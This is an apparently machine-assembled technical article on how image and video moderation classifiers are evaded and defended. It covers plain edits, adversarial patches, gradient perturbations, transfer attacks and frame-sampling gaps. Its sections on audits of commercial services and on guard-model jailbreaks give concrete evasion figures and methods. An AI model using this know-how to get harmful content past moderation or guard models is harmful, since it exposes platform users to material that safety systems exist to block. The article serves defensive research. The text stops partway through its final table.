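# Defending image and video moderation classifiers against evasion, with masked-input ensembling

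## How automated moderation works and how uploaders evade it

Content moderation means checking what people post online against the law and a platform's rules. High-traffic platforms receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day, according to *Filter-And-Refine*, a paper from TikTok (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). People could not watch that much, so software does most of the first round of checking. The main part of this software is a moderation classifier, a model that decides whether an image or video breaks a content policy. An evader is an uploader who alters harmful content so that the classifier passes it but people still recognise it. One defence against evaders is masked-input ensembling, which runs the classifier on many copies of the same input, each with a different part hidden, and combines the outputs.

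### From upload to decision

Platforms usually check a new upload against a database before running a classifier on it. They compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the hashes of files that moderators have already judged harmful. A cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so platforms prefer perceptual hashes, which are similar for files that look alike. The UK communications regulator Ofcom recommends hash matching for intimate images shared without consent and, in its *Statement* on additional safety measures, for terrorism content. Platforms also share hashes through a database run by an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). In 2024 it covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts (GIFCT, 2025), and members added about 123,500 hashes during the next year (GIFCT, 2026).

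Matching works only on material that somebody has seen before. Everything else goes to the classifier, which receives a much-reduced version of each video. A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames, so a model that accepts 16 examines fewer than one in a hundred. Choosing these frames is called frame sampling, and the simplest method takes them at even intervals. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that samples this way up to a fixed maximum number of frames. The system then compresses the visual data again before the language part of the model receives it. Resizing also removes detail. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is reduced to 400, a symbol 60 pixels across shrinks to 6. Many systems also give the classifier the title, any on-screen writing that software can read, and a transcript of the speech.

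The classifier turns all this into a score. In TikTok's system the model has to answer a question about the video with a single word, Yes or No. It computes a raw number for each word, y for Yes and n for No, and the system converts the pair into a value between 0 and 1:

score = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

The score depends only on the gap between y and n. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

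The platform then compares the score with a threshold. A harmless item that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a harmful item that scores below it is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, but it lets more harmful items through and makes evasion easier. A video with a gap of 3 has to lose all 3 points to fall below a threshold of 0.5, but losing less than 1 point is enough if the threshold is 0.9.

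Platforms still have strong reasons to raise the threshold, because harmful posts are rare. Suppose 1,000 uploads in a million break the rules, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 900 harmful items and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine flags in ten are mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* describe how the company responded to such errors by raising the thresholds of its automated systems and, in some cases, requiring several layers of review before removal. Together with other changes, these steps halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between late 2024 and the end of March 2025.

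The remaining problem looks larger or smaller depending on the denominator. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026, enforcement precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was mistaken. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals in an earlier quarter at less than 0.1% of everything posted. Both figures can be true because most posts never attract any action. Hardening a classifier by making it quicker to flag leads to more of these mistakes.

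Large models are too expensive to run on every upload, so TikTok first runs a cheaper filter. It compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and forwards only similar videos to the large model. Wang and colleagues found that the filter kept 97.5% of traffic away from the large model, and that the two stages together cost 1.5% as much as running that model on everything. They also acknowledge that the filter can miss violations. This is a serious limitation for defenders, because hardening the large model does not help catch videos that the filter has already let through.

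At the end of the pipeline, the platform removes the item, releases it or sends it to a person. The share that people handle is shrinking. Meta (2026) plans to give AI systems more of the repetitive review of graphic content and keep people on the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta staff complain the new systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Those figures are averages over content in general, with no separate result for content altered to evade moderation.

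### Dedicated classifiers, commercial services and vision-language models

A dedicated classifier is a small network trained for one policy or a few. Until recently, a large platform might run many of them; ByteDance's new system replaced more than 1,000. ByteDance still trains a small network when a dangerous trend spreads, using fewer than 50 example videos and features that the main model has already computed. Such a classifier takes little time and few resources to build, but it covers only the kinds of content in its examples.

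Commercial moderation services let a company send images to another company's model. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) audited three of these services in *Old Tricks, New Models* and found that simple edits could evade all three. OpenAI's omni-moderation returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a confidence score for each category. Amazon Rekognition returns labels from a three-level hierarchy, such as "Graphic Violence", with confidence scores. Google Cloud SafeSearch rates five categories on a scale from very unlikely to very likely. Customers of Amazon's and Google's services have to decide what counts as unsafe, so two customers of the same service can have different weaknesses. The services also differ in what they cover. OpenAI's checks for hate and harassment only in text, so when it passes a hateful image, the cause may be this gap in coverage rather than evasion.

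A vision-language model is a large language model that also accepts images. Its operator can state the policy in words and change it without building a new classifier. One openly available example is ShieldGemma 2, a four-billion-parameter model that Google trained to judge sexual, dangerous and violent images (ShieldGemma Team, 2025, *ShieldGemma 2*). On Google's own test of about 500 synthetic images per policy, 80.3% of its flags for violence were correct, and it caught 90.4% of the violent images. The general-purpose GPT-4o mini, given the same policy, caught every violent image, but only 40.2% of its flags were correct, so a perfect catch rate can result largely from flagging too many images. The categories also overlap, since OpenAI built its commercial service on GPT-4o, which is also a vision-language model.

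Safety training can also make large models refuse to describe harmful videos. Yang and colleagues found that commercial models did this for some of the videos in their tests, which is one reason ByteDance trained its own. In simulation, ByteDance's new system cut the share of views going to missed violations from 0.255% to 0.146%. Its measure of false alarms fell from 35.4% to 22.3%. The main model costs about $180 to run per million videos, compared with more than $3,000 for the commercial models tested.

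### KuaiMod, a deployed video system

*VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes KuaiMod, the moderation system of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. KuaiMod is built on a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, which receives frames from the video, the title, on-screen text, a speech transcript and users' comments. The model first describes the content, then looks for explicit violations in each input and checks whether it can already assign a category. If it cannot, it checks the comments for signs of how viewers reacted. Finally, it gives a verdict and its reasons. The original scheme had 15 categories of violation, and the live one has more than 100. Engineers retrain the model daily on a few hundred cases in which its verdict and users' reactions disagreed.

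On a benchmark of 1,000 Kuaishou videos, 422 of them harmful, KuaiMod classified 92.4% correctly. It caught 84.6% of the harmful videos and missed about 65. The benchmark used ordinary uploads, so it doesn't measure resistance to evasion. The researchers also kept only videos on which the human annotators agreed, so the result probably overstates KuaiMod's accuracy on borderline material. In live trials, user reports fell by 24% on one of Kuaishou's apps and 19% on another, but KuaiMod examined only videos that users had already reported more than five times. The trials therefore show that it can confirm complaints, but they are weaker evidence of how well it judges new uploads, which have no reports or comments.

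Kuaishou's cluster of 48 graphics cards handles 6.81 videos a second, or about 588,000 a day, and the daily intake averages 600,000. The cluster therefore has no spare capacity for a second forward pass (one run of a model on one input) per video, so a defence that runs a model repeatedly would need more machines.

### What evaders want and what they know

An evader wants the classifier to label harmful content "safe" while people can still recognise it. Anyone can get a violent image past a classifier by blurring it heavily, but then viewers can't see the violence either. Much research on fooling image models counts any wrong label as a success, but an evader gains nothing if a violent picture is labelled sexual and the platform removes it anyway. Evaders also rarely want a false "unsafe", which would only take down their own post. A defender can therefore treat a single credible "unsafe",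 from one frame or one version of an image, as grounds for a closer look, though this produces more false positives.

Evaders differ in how much they know about the classifier. Those who have the model itself can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the score. Anyone can download Google's ShieldGemma 2, so a platform that uses it unchanged should assume that evaders can do this. Other evaders can only submit content and see the result. Commercial moderation services return results to any customer, often with a confidence score that shows whether an alteration is helping, and OpenAI's service is free within its usage limits. On a social platform, uploaders learn only whether the post stayed up, and they cannot easily tell which stage of the pipeline caught it.

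An evader who knows nothing about the target classifier can still develop an attack on a substitute model and then try it on the target. Earlier work that Alecci and colleagues review found that these attacks work less well when the substitute differs from the target in training data or design. Keeping the classifier secret therefore offers some protection against more elaborate methods, but very little against simple edits, which require no substitute.

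### Four routes past a classifier

Plain edits are changes that any image program can make without the evader calculating anything, such as blurring, adding noise or altering the colours. They sometimes work because the altered picture is unlike the images the classifier was trained on, while people can still easily recognise what it shows.

A perturbation is a small change spread over the whole image, usually computed to mislead a model. The computation starts from the score's sensitivity to each pixel. To a first approximation, the total change in the score is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change multiplied by that sensitivity. An image may have a million pixels, so changing each one very slightly in the direction that lowers the score adds up to a large drop, although a viewer may notice nothing.

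An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels the evader can set to any values to mislead the model. It might look like a sticker or a logo in one corner. The evader doesn't try to hide the patch from people and can leave the harmful content next to it unchanged. The patch pulls the model's output so strongly towards "safe" that the rest of the image no longer decides the result.

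The remaining route is to place the harmful content where the model does not process it, or processes it too coarsely. Uploaders can put it between the sampled frames of a video, or in a small detail or one panel of a collage in a still image. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) concentrate on simple tactics of this kind in *VMODA*, and argue that vision-language models tend to describe a scene as a whole and overlook small, localised features. ByteDance has encountered similar tricks, and Yang and colleagues expanded their training descriptions to cover split-screen effects.

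### The Christchurch video, 2019

The best-documented case of mass evasion concerns file matching more than classifiers. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched live. Facebook removed the recording after the police made contact, and hashed it so that its systems would automatically delete visually similar copies, according to the company's deputy general counsel in *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019).

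Over the next 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after they had appeared, so about one in five of the copies it found had got past the upload check. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) attributes this to a core group that kept uploading versions edited to defeat detection, and to many other people who unintentionally made matching harder, for instance by filming a screen with a phone. Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct variants and began matching soundtracks to find copies whose images had changed too much to match. Facebook later put its total removals connected with the shootings at 4.5 million items, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

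Rosen's figures do not separate deliberate evasion from accident, so the one in five does not measure how skilled the evaders were. Facebook's classifiers had also missed the original, unaltered broadcast. Rosen said this was because they had too few training examples and because such footage resembles video games. A system sensitive enough to catch the broadcast might also have flagged thousands of harmless game streams, making the real emergency hard to find.

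### Masked-input ensembling in outline

Masked-input ensembling works because an adversarial patch occupies only part of an image. For example, a sticker in the top left corner of a violent photograph might make the classifier answer "safe". The defender makes four copies of the photograph and covers a different quarter of each with a grey rectangle. Three copies still contain the sticker, and the classifier may pass all three. In the remaining copy, the mask hides the sticker, so the classifier flags the copy if enough of the violence lies in the other three quarters. The defender still needs a rule for weighing one "unsafe" against three "safe", and must run the classifier four times instead of once. No single mask would fully cover a sticker that straddles two quarters, so practical designs use overlapping masks. A mask that covers the sticker can also hide harmful content confined to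 the same corner. A perturbation spread over the whole image partly survives in every copy, so the method is mainly a defence against patches.

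## Measuring how easily an image classifier is evaded

The attack success rate is the usual measure of whether masking, retraining or another defence has made a moderation classifier harder to evade. It is the share of items flagged in their original form that the classifier passes after they are altered.

### The test procedure

The tester first submits each unaltered image and records the decision. Images that pass at this stage drop out of the test, because an evader would have no reason to alter them. The tester then alters every remaining image, submits it again and counts the decisions that change from "unsafe" to "safe". If f(x) is the decision on image x, and T(x) is the same image after alteration T, then:

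attack success rate of T = (number of images with f(x) = unsafe and f(T(x)) = safe) / (number of images with f(x) = unsafe)

Suppose a classifier flags 800 of 1,000 violent photographs, and converting the flagged photographs to greyscale gets 160 of those 800 past it. The attack success rate is 160/800, or 20%. The 200 photographs that the classifier missed at the start are excluded because it gets them wrong even when nobody tries to evade it.

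Starting from the system's own decision also avoids arguments about labels. Bao and colleagues found inconsistent or disputable labels in five popular benchmarks of harmful images. Another benchmark, *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), contains about 10,000 images in 11 harmful categories, and its annotators agreed only moderately (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). When Google relabelled part of it for *ShieldGemma 2*, far fewer images counted as violent or dangerous. A tester who relied on the original labels would count a harmless picture wrongly labelled "violent" as a successful evasion whenever the classifier correctly passed it.

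The procedure wrongly counts an evasion when a classifier flags a harmless picture and then correctly passes the altered copy. Testers can reduce these errors by checking that the flagged images are harmful.

A low attack success rate is also no proof of a good classifier. One that flags everything scores 0%. One that flags only the most blatant images may score well too, because those images lie far above its threshold. Testers therefore need two more figures: the share of harmful images caught before alteration, and the share of harmless images wrongly flagged. The first combines with the attack success rate like this:

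share of harmful images still caught = share caught unaltered × (1 − attack success rate)

A classifier that catches 60% of harmful images and has an attack success rate of 10% still catches 54% after attackers alter them. One that catches 90% and has an attack success rate of 25% still catches 67.5%, so the classifier that is easier to evade can be more useful.

### Limiting how much the image may change

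Any classifier will pass an image once enough noise covers it, so a test of evasion must limit how much the image is degraded. In a July 2026 audit of commercial services, Alecci and colleagues found that, with no such limit, one kind of random noise made OpenAI's service pass every pornographic image it had flagged, at one or more of the strengths tried. This is little evidence of how easily the service is evaded, because people may not have been able to recognise the noisiest versions either.

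The audit set its limit with the Multi-Scale Structural Similarity Index Measure (MS-SSIM), which compares two images region by region. In each region it compares brightness (l), contrast (c) and structure (s), where structure means how closely the light and dark pixels of one image follow those of the other. It then shrinks both images and repeats the comparison, so that it covers fine detail as well as overall layout. Leaving out the fixed weights on each term, the score over M sizes is:

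MS-SSIM = l × (c₁ × s₁) × (c₂ × s₂) × … × (c_M × s_M)

Identical images score 1. For each image and each type of edit, Alecci and colleagues took the strongest version they had made that still met a chosen minimum score. They computed the attack success rate from those versions.

MS-SSIM is only a rough stand-in for human recognition. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that measures of this family capture similarity of meaning poorly. In an extreme case, a photographic negative, every light area becomes dark, so the structure term turns negative and the images count as very different, yet most people can still tell what the negative shows. Conversely, an edit could destroy a small hateful symbol in a large photograph and leave the score close to 1. A defender who uses MS-SSIM should therefore also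 have people look at a sample of the altered images.

### The July 2026 audit of three commercial services

Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They tested seven simple image edits. Three are fixed (converting to greyscale, swapping the colour channels and inverting the colours), and four vary in strength (two kinds of blur and two kinds of random noise).

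OpenAI's service gives a yes-or-no answer, but the auditors had to derive one for the others. They counted an image as unsafe if Amazon's service returned any moderation label, or if Google's rated a relevant category "likely" or "very likely". A customer using different cut-offs would measure different attack success rates on the same services.

All three services judged the same 1,000 pornographic images. Before any editing, Google's flagged 985 of them, Amazon's 962 and OpenAI's 912. The auditors then tested OpenAI's service alone on two more datasets. From UnsafeBench they kept the 3,010 images in the sexual, violent and self-harm categories, of which the service flagged 704. From Hateful Memes, a set of 11,605 memes that Meta released for research, it flagged 1,337. The attack success rates for the fixed edits were:

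| Edit | Amazon, pornographic images | Google, pornographic images | OpenAI, pornographic images | OpenAI, UnsafeBench | OpenAI, Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |
| Inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |

Inverting the colours got 423 of 962 images past Amazon's service but only 62 of 985 past Google's. Neither company publishes enough about its model to explain the difference. A defender could probably improve Amazon's result by also running the classifier on the negative of each upload, which takes only one more forward pass per image.

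Random noise is harder to undo. With the similarity limit at 0.6, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, had an attack success rate of 45.53% against Amazon, 31.68% against Google and 30.37% against OpenAI. Of the 1,000 pornographic images, Amazon still caught about 524 of those it had originally flagged, Google about 673 and OpenAI about 635. The gap between Google and OpenAI is too small to rank them, since it could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

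The same edits worked much better on UnsafeBench than on pornography. One likely reason is that the pornographic images were clearer cases. OpenAI's service flagged 91% of them but only 23% of the UnsafeBench images, and a small edit is enough to bring an image that barely crosses the threshold back below it. Within UnsafeBench, self-harm content was the easiest to get past the service, followed by sexual content, and violence was the hardest at most similarity limits. A platform that reports only one average for all its policies could miss a weakness like the one for self-harm.

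OpenAI's service does not check images for hate, so it must have flagged the 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence. The 21.47% therefore measures how easily an edit removes those other flags, and is almost no evidence of how easily an edit hides hate in a meme.

The audit has other limits. It compared the three companies only on pornography, because running every service on every dataset would have cost too much, and it left out openly available models such as ShieldGemma 2. It used MS-SSIM rather than a panel of viewers to measure whether an image stayed recognisable. It also tested each edit separately, but a real evader can try several and keep whichever works, so the true risk from plain edits may be higher than any single figure in the table.

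### How computed perturbations work

A perturbation chosen by an evader can lower a classifier's score far more than random noise can, while changing the image far less. Random changes mostly cancel out, because about half raise the score and half lower it. An evader who knows the gradient, which lists how sensitive the score is to each pixel value, can choose the direction of each change so that they all lower the score.

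A small image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. If changing any one value by a single brightness level, out of 255, moved the gap between the model's "Yes" and "No" by 0.00002 points, changing every value so that all the changes push the gap the same way would move it by 3 points, enough to take a score from 0.95 to 0.5. Changes in random directions would typically move it by only about 0.008 points. The advantage of coordinated changes over random ones grows with the square root of the number of values and is nearly 400-fold here.

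Adding up the effects of single values gives only an approximation, which becomes less accurate as the changes grow. Stronger methods therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The best known, projected gradient descent (PGD), also keeps every value within a fixed distance of its original. Researchers usually write this limit as a fraction of 255, so 8/255 means no colour value may change by more than 8 levels.

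### Results on models that anyone can download

Qu and colleagues compared random and computed changes on seven openly available classifiers. They limited every change to 1% of the brightness range and started from images that each classifier had judged correctly. For the five small dedicated classifiers, random noise left at least 99.9% of decisions correct, while PGD left at most 0.3% correct.

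The other two, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, were general vision-language models and were more robust. On real photographs, 71.2% of LLaVA's decisions and 47.2% of InstructBLIP's survived PGD. A different gradient method cut those figures to 45.8% and 16.3%, so testing with only one attack can greatly overstate robustness. These percentages also include harmless images that the attack pushed towards "unsafe", so they do not measure evasion alone.

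Most of the classifiers were easier to fool with AI-generated images than with photographs. Qu and colleagues found that the small classifiers were generally less confident about AI-generated images, so their scores were closer to the threshold.

When Meta released its guard model, which screens conversations between people and chatbots, it tested how easily the model could be evaded. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model wrongly passed 21% of 100 harmful requests containing an image, and 70% after PGD with a limit of 8/255. Both percentages are of all 100 requests, including those the model missed without any attack. If the attack did not cause the model to catch any of the 21 it had missed, then it got 49 of the 79 flagged requests past the model, an attack success rate of about 62%.

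The same attack was much weaker when Llama Guard also received the chatbot's answer and classified that answer. The share wrongly passed rose from 6% to 22%, and to only 27% when the attacker could change the image without limit. Chi and colleagues explain that the model relies mainly on the answer's text, which changes to the image do not affect. A platform can get similar protection from evidence outside the image, such as a video's speech transcript or users' comments, if the harm also appears there.

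Both sets of results are from 2024, and the models are now old, but more recent work still finds the problem. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested several newer open models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision. It computed perturbations using only the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language part to process. These small changes substantially altered the text the models produced about an image.

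Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, tested the opposite attack, making four guard models flag harmless pictures. With full access to each model and a perturbation limit of 16/255, they succeeded for roughly 76% to 86% of the pictures. The experiment shows that perturbations can control the decisions even of models built for moderation. If a platform treats any single "unsafe" answer as decisive, somebody could use such pictures to get other people's posts removed.

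### From a public model to a hidden one

All of these attacks need the model's gradient, which a commercial service does not reveal. A perturbation computed on a public substitute may still work on the hidden model, an effect called transfer. Transfer can happen because models trained on similar images often rely on similar visual features.

Knowing only part of a detector helps an attacker a great deal. LAION, an organisation that publishes large image datasets, filters them with a detector made of a small classifier on top of CLIP. CLIP is a public model that converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar for a picture and a matching description. Croce and colleagues attacked the detector with a limit of 8/255. It caught 99.6% of unaltered pornographic images, 28.2% of altered ones when the attacker knew CLIP but not the small classifier, and none when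 the attacker knew both.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked commercial systems whose design they did not know, using perturbations computed on several public CLIP models. In a moderation case study, they took ten explicit images that two commercial detectors had flagged with average confidence above 98%, and made ten perturbed versions of each. Both detectors rated all 100 versions neutral, with average confidence of about 91%. Three commercial image generators refused every request to redraw the originals as cartoons, but accepted between 70% and 100% of the same requests for the perturbed versions, depending on the generator and the method used to compute the perturbation. The resulting cartoons were still explicit.

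The 100% attack success rate comes from only ten original images, which the researchers chose by hand. Zhang and colleagues also report that images with prominent text were harder to disguise, because many models read text well, and that the perturbations could be visible at high resolution. But they used only a basic method known for about a decade, so a more determined attacker could probably do better.

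Shi and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one guard model transferred to another in only 0.7% to 3.7% of cases, which they attribute to the models' different vision encoders. The two findings are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues targeted several public models at once, which favours changes that work on many models, whereas Shi and colleagues fitted each perturbation to a single encoder. Since an evader may use the more effective method, the safer test is to compute perturbations on several public models, submit them to the hidden system and report their success rate next to that of plain edits.

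Zhang and colleagues point out that even if a defence stopped 95% of attacks, an attacker could prepare many variants and check them privately before posting. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Attempts on the same image are probably not independent, so the real figure could be lower. Limiting how often a customer can query a service, and how precise a score it returns, slows this search.

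### Adversarial training

Cleaning up each upload before classification helps only a little, even though perturbations consist of fine detail that cleaning might be expected to remove. When Shi and colleagues recompressed their perturbed pictures as JPEG files, the attack success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision fell from 78.4% to 71.2%. The best smoothing filter they tried lowered it to 61.4%.

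Adversarial training changes the model instead. During training, the developer repeatedly computes perturbations against the current version of the model and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Croce and colleagues used a form of this that needs no labels. If φ_orig(x) is the original CLIP embedding of image x, φ is the new model and d is a perturbation within the limit, training adjusts φ to make this quantity small:

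the largest value, over all allowed d, of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + d)‖²

The embedding of the worst perturbed copy should stay close to the clean image's original embedding. The developers trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, so they needed no harmful images for this step. They then built a simple detector that gives each new image the label of the most similar example in a small labelled set.

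This detector caught 98.4% of unaltered pornographic images and 82.8% of perturbed ones. The same design with ordinary CLIP fell from 99.4% to 4.2%. The test allowed perturbations up to twice as large as those used in training, which makes the result more convincing. The attacker knew the retrained CLIP model but not the labelled examples, so a fully informed attacker might do better.

The improvement came with more false positives. The retrained detector wrongly flagged 7.8% of harmless images, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector and 4.6% for the version with ordinary CLIP. Out of a million harmless uploads, the retrained detector would wrongly flag about 78,000 and LAION's about 18,000. Using LAION's detector and the retrained one together caught 91% of perturbed pornographic images but flagged 10.4% of harmless ones. *PDA* (2026), which proposes a different defence, also notes that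 defences applied during training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

Adversarial training requires a lot of extra computation, but only during training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses three attack steps for each training example. Each step requires running the model and computing a gradient, so that stage of training needs roughly four times the usual computation. The trained model still needs only one forward pass per image. Masked-input ensembling, by contrast, can use an existing model but adds forward passes for every upload. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so training on small perturbations prepares a model poorly for an adversarial patch, whose pixels can take any value.

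In ShieldGemma 2, "adversarial data" means borderline images, such as a scene almost violent enough to break the policy, rather than images with perturbations computed to mislead the model. Google's developers found image descriptions that an earlier ShieldGemma model and a much larger model classified differently, generated pictures from those descriptions, and added the pictures to the training data.

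Google measured the effect by training a second version without these pictures. On Google's own test set, including them raised the share of violence flags that were correct by 4.2 percentage points and the share of violent images caught by 0.8 points. Both measures also improved for dangerous content. For sexual content, the share of flags that were correct rose slightly, but the share of images caught fell from 91.4% to 89.7%. The main benefit was fewer false positives, which is useful to a platform but doesn't show that the model is harder to evade. Google published no results for ShieldGemma 2 on images with plain edits or computed perturbations, so a platform that wants to use the model would have to run those tests itself.

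## Choosing which video frames to check

### Google's video service in 2017

A classifier can miss harm in a video because it never receives the frames that show it. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, exposed this weakness in what was then a new commercial service for labelling the contents of videos. They took three of Google's own sample videos and inserted an unrelated still image once every two seconds. The service then labelled each video as if it contained only the inserted image. When they inserted a car into a film about animals, the top label was "Audi", with 98% confidence. At 25 frames a second, the car filled only one frame in 50, so a viewer would hardly notice it.

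In a follow-up, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (2017), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues explained the result. They made a one-minute video in which every frame showed the same building, then replaced one frame in each second with a picture of a car. All the labels described a car when the picture was the first frame of each second, and a building when it was in any other position, so the service was reading only the first frame of each second.

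Hosseini and colleagues proposed choosing the frames at random instead, at the same rate. They couldn't change Google's service, so they tested the equivalent by inserting the images at random positions. Even with two images inserted per second, the service returned mostly the original labels and none for the inserted image.

These tests date from spring 2017 and are weak evidence about Google's service today. Predictable sampling is still common, though, for example at ByteDance. An evader who knows which positions will be sampled can fill them with harmless images or put a harmful clip between them. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) call a miss "omission" when it occurs because few or none of the harmful frames were sampled, and "suppression" when harmful frames were sampled but the model lost or ignored the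 evidence.

### Uniform, similarity-based and prompt-guided sampling

Uniform sampling takes frames at fixed intervals, usually including the first and last. This takes almost no computation because it doesn't need a model to choose the frames. Many models take 8, 16 or 32 frames however long the video is, so longer videos have longer gaps between frames, and the system misses anything that starts and ends within a gap. The first and last frames are often blank or static, so including them wastes part of a small sample.

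Similarity-based sampling starts with more frames and drops near-duplicates. *ShareGPT4Video* (2024), which produced detailed video captions for training other models, takes a frame every two seconds and keeps it only if its CLIP embedding differs enough from that of the last frame kept. It always keeps the first and last frames. A two-minute video needs about 60 runs of CLIP's image encoder, which is much smaller than a typical vision-language model.

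This method should work well when somebody splices a violent clip into a cooking video, because the two look different. It is weaker when harmful content changes the picture only slightly. If a person in a static scene takes out a small weapon, the new frame may be so similar to the last one that the sampler drops it as a duplicate. A video with many scene changes can also yield more distinct frames than the model accepts.

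Prompt-guided sampling scores each candidate frame by how relevant it is to the question that the model has to answer. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding*, take one candidate per second and score it with BLIP, a small model that measures how well an image matches a text. They then look for the set of M frames that makes this quantity as large as possible:

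(sum of the relevance scores of the chosen frames) + λ × (how evenly the frames cover the video)

The number λ sets how much coverage matters. If λ is 0, the method takes the M highest-scoring frames, which may all come from one scene. If λ is very large, it divides the video into equal intervals and takes the highest-scoring frame from each. The standard version compares the average score of the top M frames with the average of all frames. If the difference is large, it takes the top M. Otherwise it splits the video in half, gives each half an equal share of the M frames and repeats the comparison there. With 32 frames, this raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2-VL on a test of questions about long videos from 55.5% to 60.5%.

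BLIP has to process 120 candidates from a two-minute video before the main model starts. *FRAG* (2025) needs far more computation. It uses a full vision-language model to judge whether each of 256 evenly spaced frames contains enough information to answer the question, then keeps the 32 with the highest probability of "yes". For one eight-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the same long-video test from 53.0% to 57.0%. On videos averaging less than a minute, accuracy rose only from 80.5% to 80.6%, because 32 evenly spaced frames already covered most of the content. A short-video platform would therefore gain little. A platform with enough compute for 256 forward passes per video could use them to check each frame for policy violations, and would then have no reason to discard any.

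Scoring frames with a smaller model can remove most of the benefit. When *FRAG* used a small image-text model as the scorer, average accuracy over five tests was 66.8%, compared with 66.7% for uniform sampling. To save time, *MetaSampling* (Dahal and Banerjee, 2026) instead runs an existing sampler twice. It picks 12 frames from the whole video to find the relevant parts, then divides the remaining frames among six intervals, with at least four for each. Applied to Tang and colleagues' sampler, this cut the average number of frames from 61 to 52 and the time per question from 10.3 to 8.7 seconds, with slightly higher accuracy. Dahal and Banerjee computed the relevance scores or embeddings beforehand, so a platform would need more time than this. The minimum per interval is also useful for moderation, since it leaves no long stretch of video entirely unchecked.

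How well prompt-guided sampling works also depends on the question. *KFS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for frame selection, reports that relevance-based methods often do worse than uniform sampling when the question has little connection to what the video shows. "Does this video break any of our rules?" is probably such a question. Asking about each rule separately would give the sampler something more specific to look for, but a system with more than 100 violation categories, such as KuaiMod, would then need many more scores per frame.

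### How many frames a short clip requires

Suppose a 120-second video contains a 4-second harmful clip, and a system samples 16 evenly spaced frames, including the first and last. The frames are 120/15 = 8 seconds apart, so the clip can fit between two of them. If the evader places the clip at random, a sampled frame falls within it about half the time (48%). An evader who knows which frames are sampled can always place the clip between them. In a one-minute video, the 16 frames would be only 4 seconds apart, so at least one would always fall within the clip.

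Choosing 16 frames independently at random removes the evader's advantage but doesn't improve the average. Each random frame misses the clip with probability 1 − 4/120, so the chance that all 16 miss is:

(1 − 4/120)¹⁶ ≈ 0.58

This is worse than the 52% for evenly spaced frames and a randomly placed clip, because random frames sometimes cluster and leave long gaps. A 99% chance of at least one hit requires about 136 random frames.

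Even spacing can do much better than that. If the frames are no further apart than the length of the clip, one of them must land on it. For a video of length T and a clip of length L, both in seconds, the number of frames is:

T/L + 1 = 120/4 + 1 = 31

These 31 frames guarantee a hit on any clip of at least 4 seconds, even if the evader knows every position. Shorter clips can be missed, so the platform has to decide how short a clip it needs to catch. Guaranteeing a hit on a 1-second clip in the same video would take 121 frames, and a 4-second clip in an hour-long video would take 901.

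A platform that can check only 16 frames per video should still make their positions unpredictable. It can space the frames evenly but start at a random point, called a random offset. In a two-minute video, the frames are then 7.5 seconds apart, and the chance that one falls within a 4-second clip is 4/7.5, or 53%, wherever the evader puts the clip. Alternatively, the platform can divide the video into 16 intervals of 7.5 seconds and check one random frame from each. The chance is again 53% if the clip lies inside one interval, but it falls to 46% if the clip is split evenly between two.

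| Sampling method | Missed with 16 frames, clip placed at random | Missed with 16 frames, worst placement | Frames needed to guarantee a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing, known positions | 52% | 100% | 31 |
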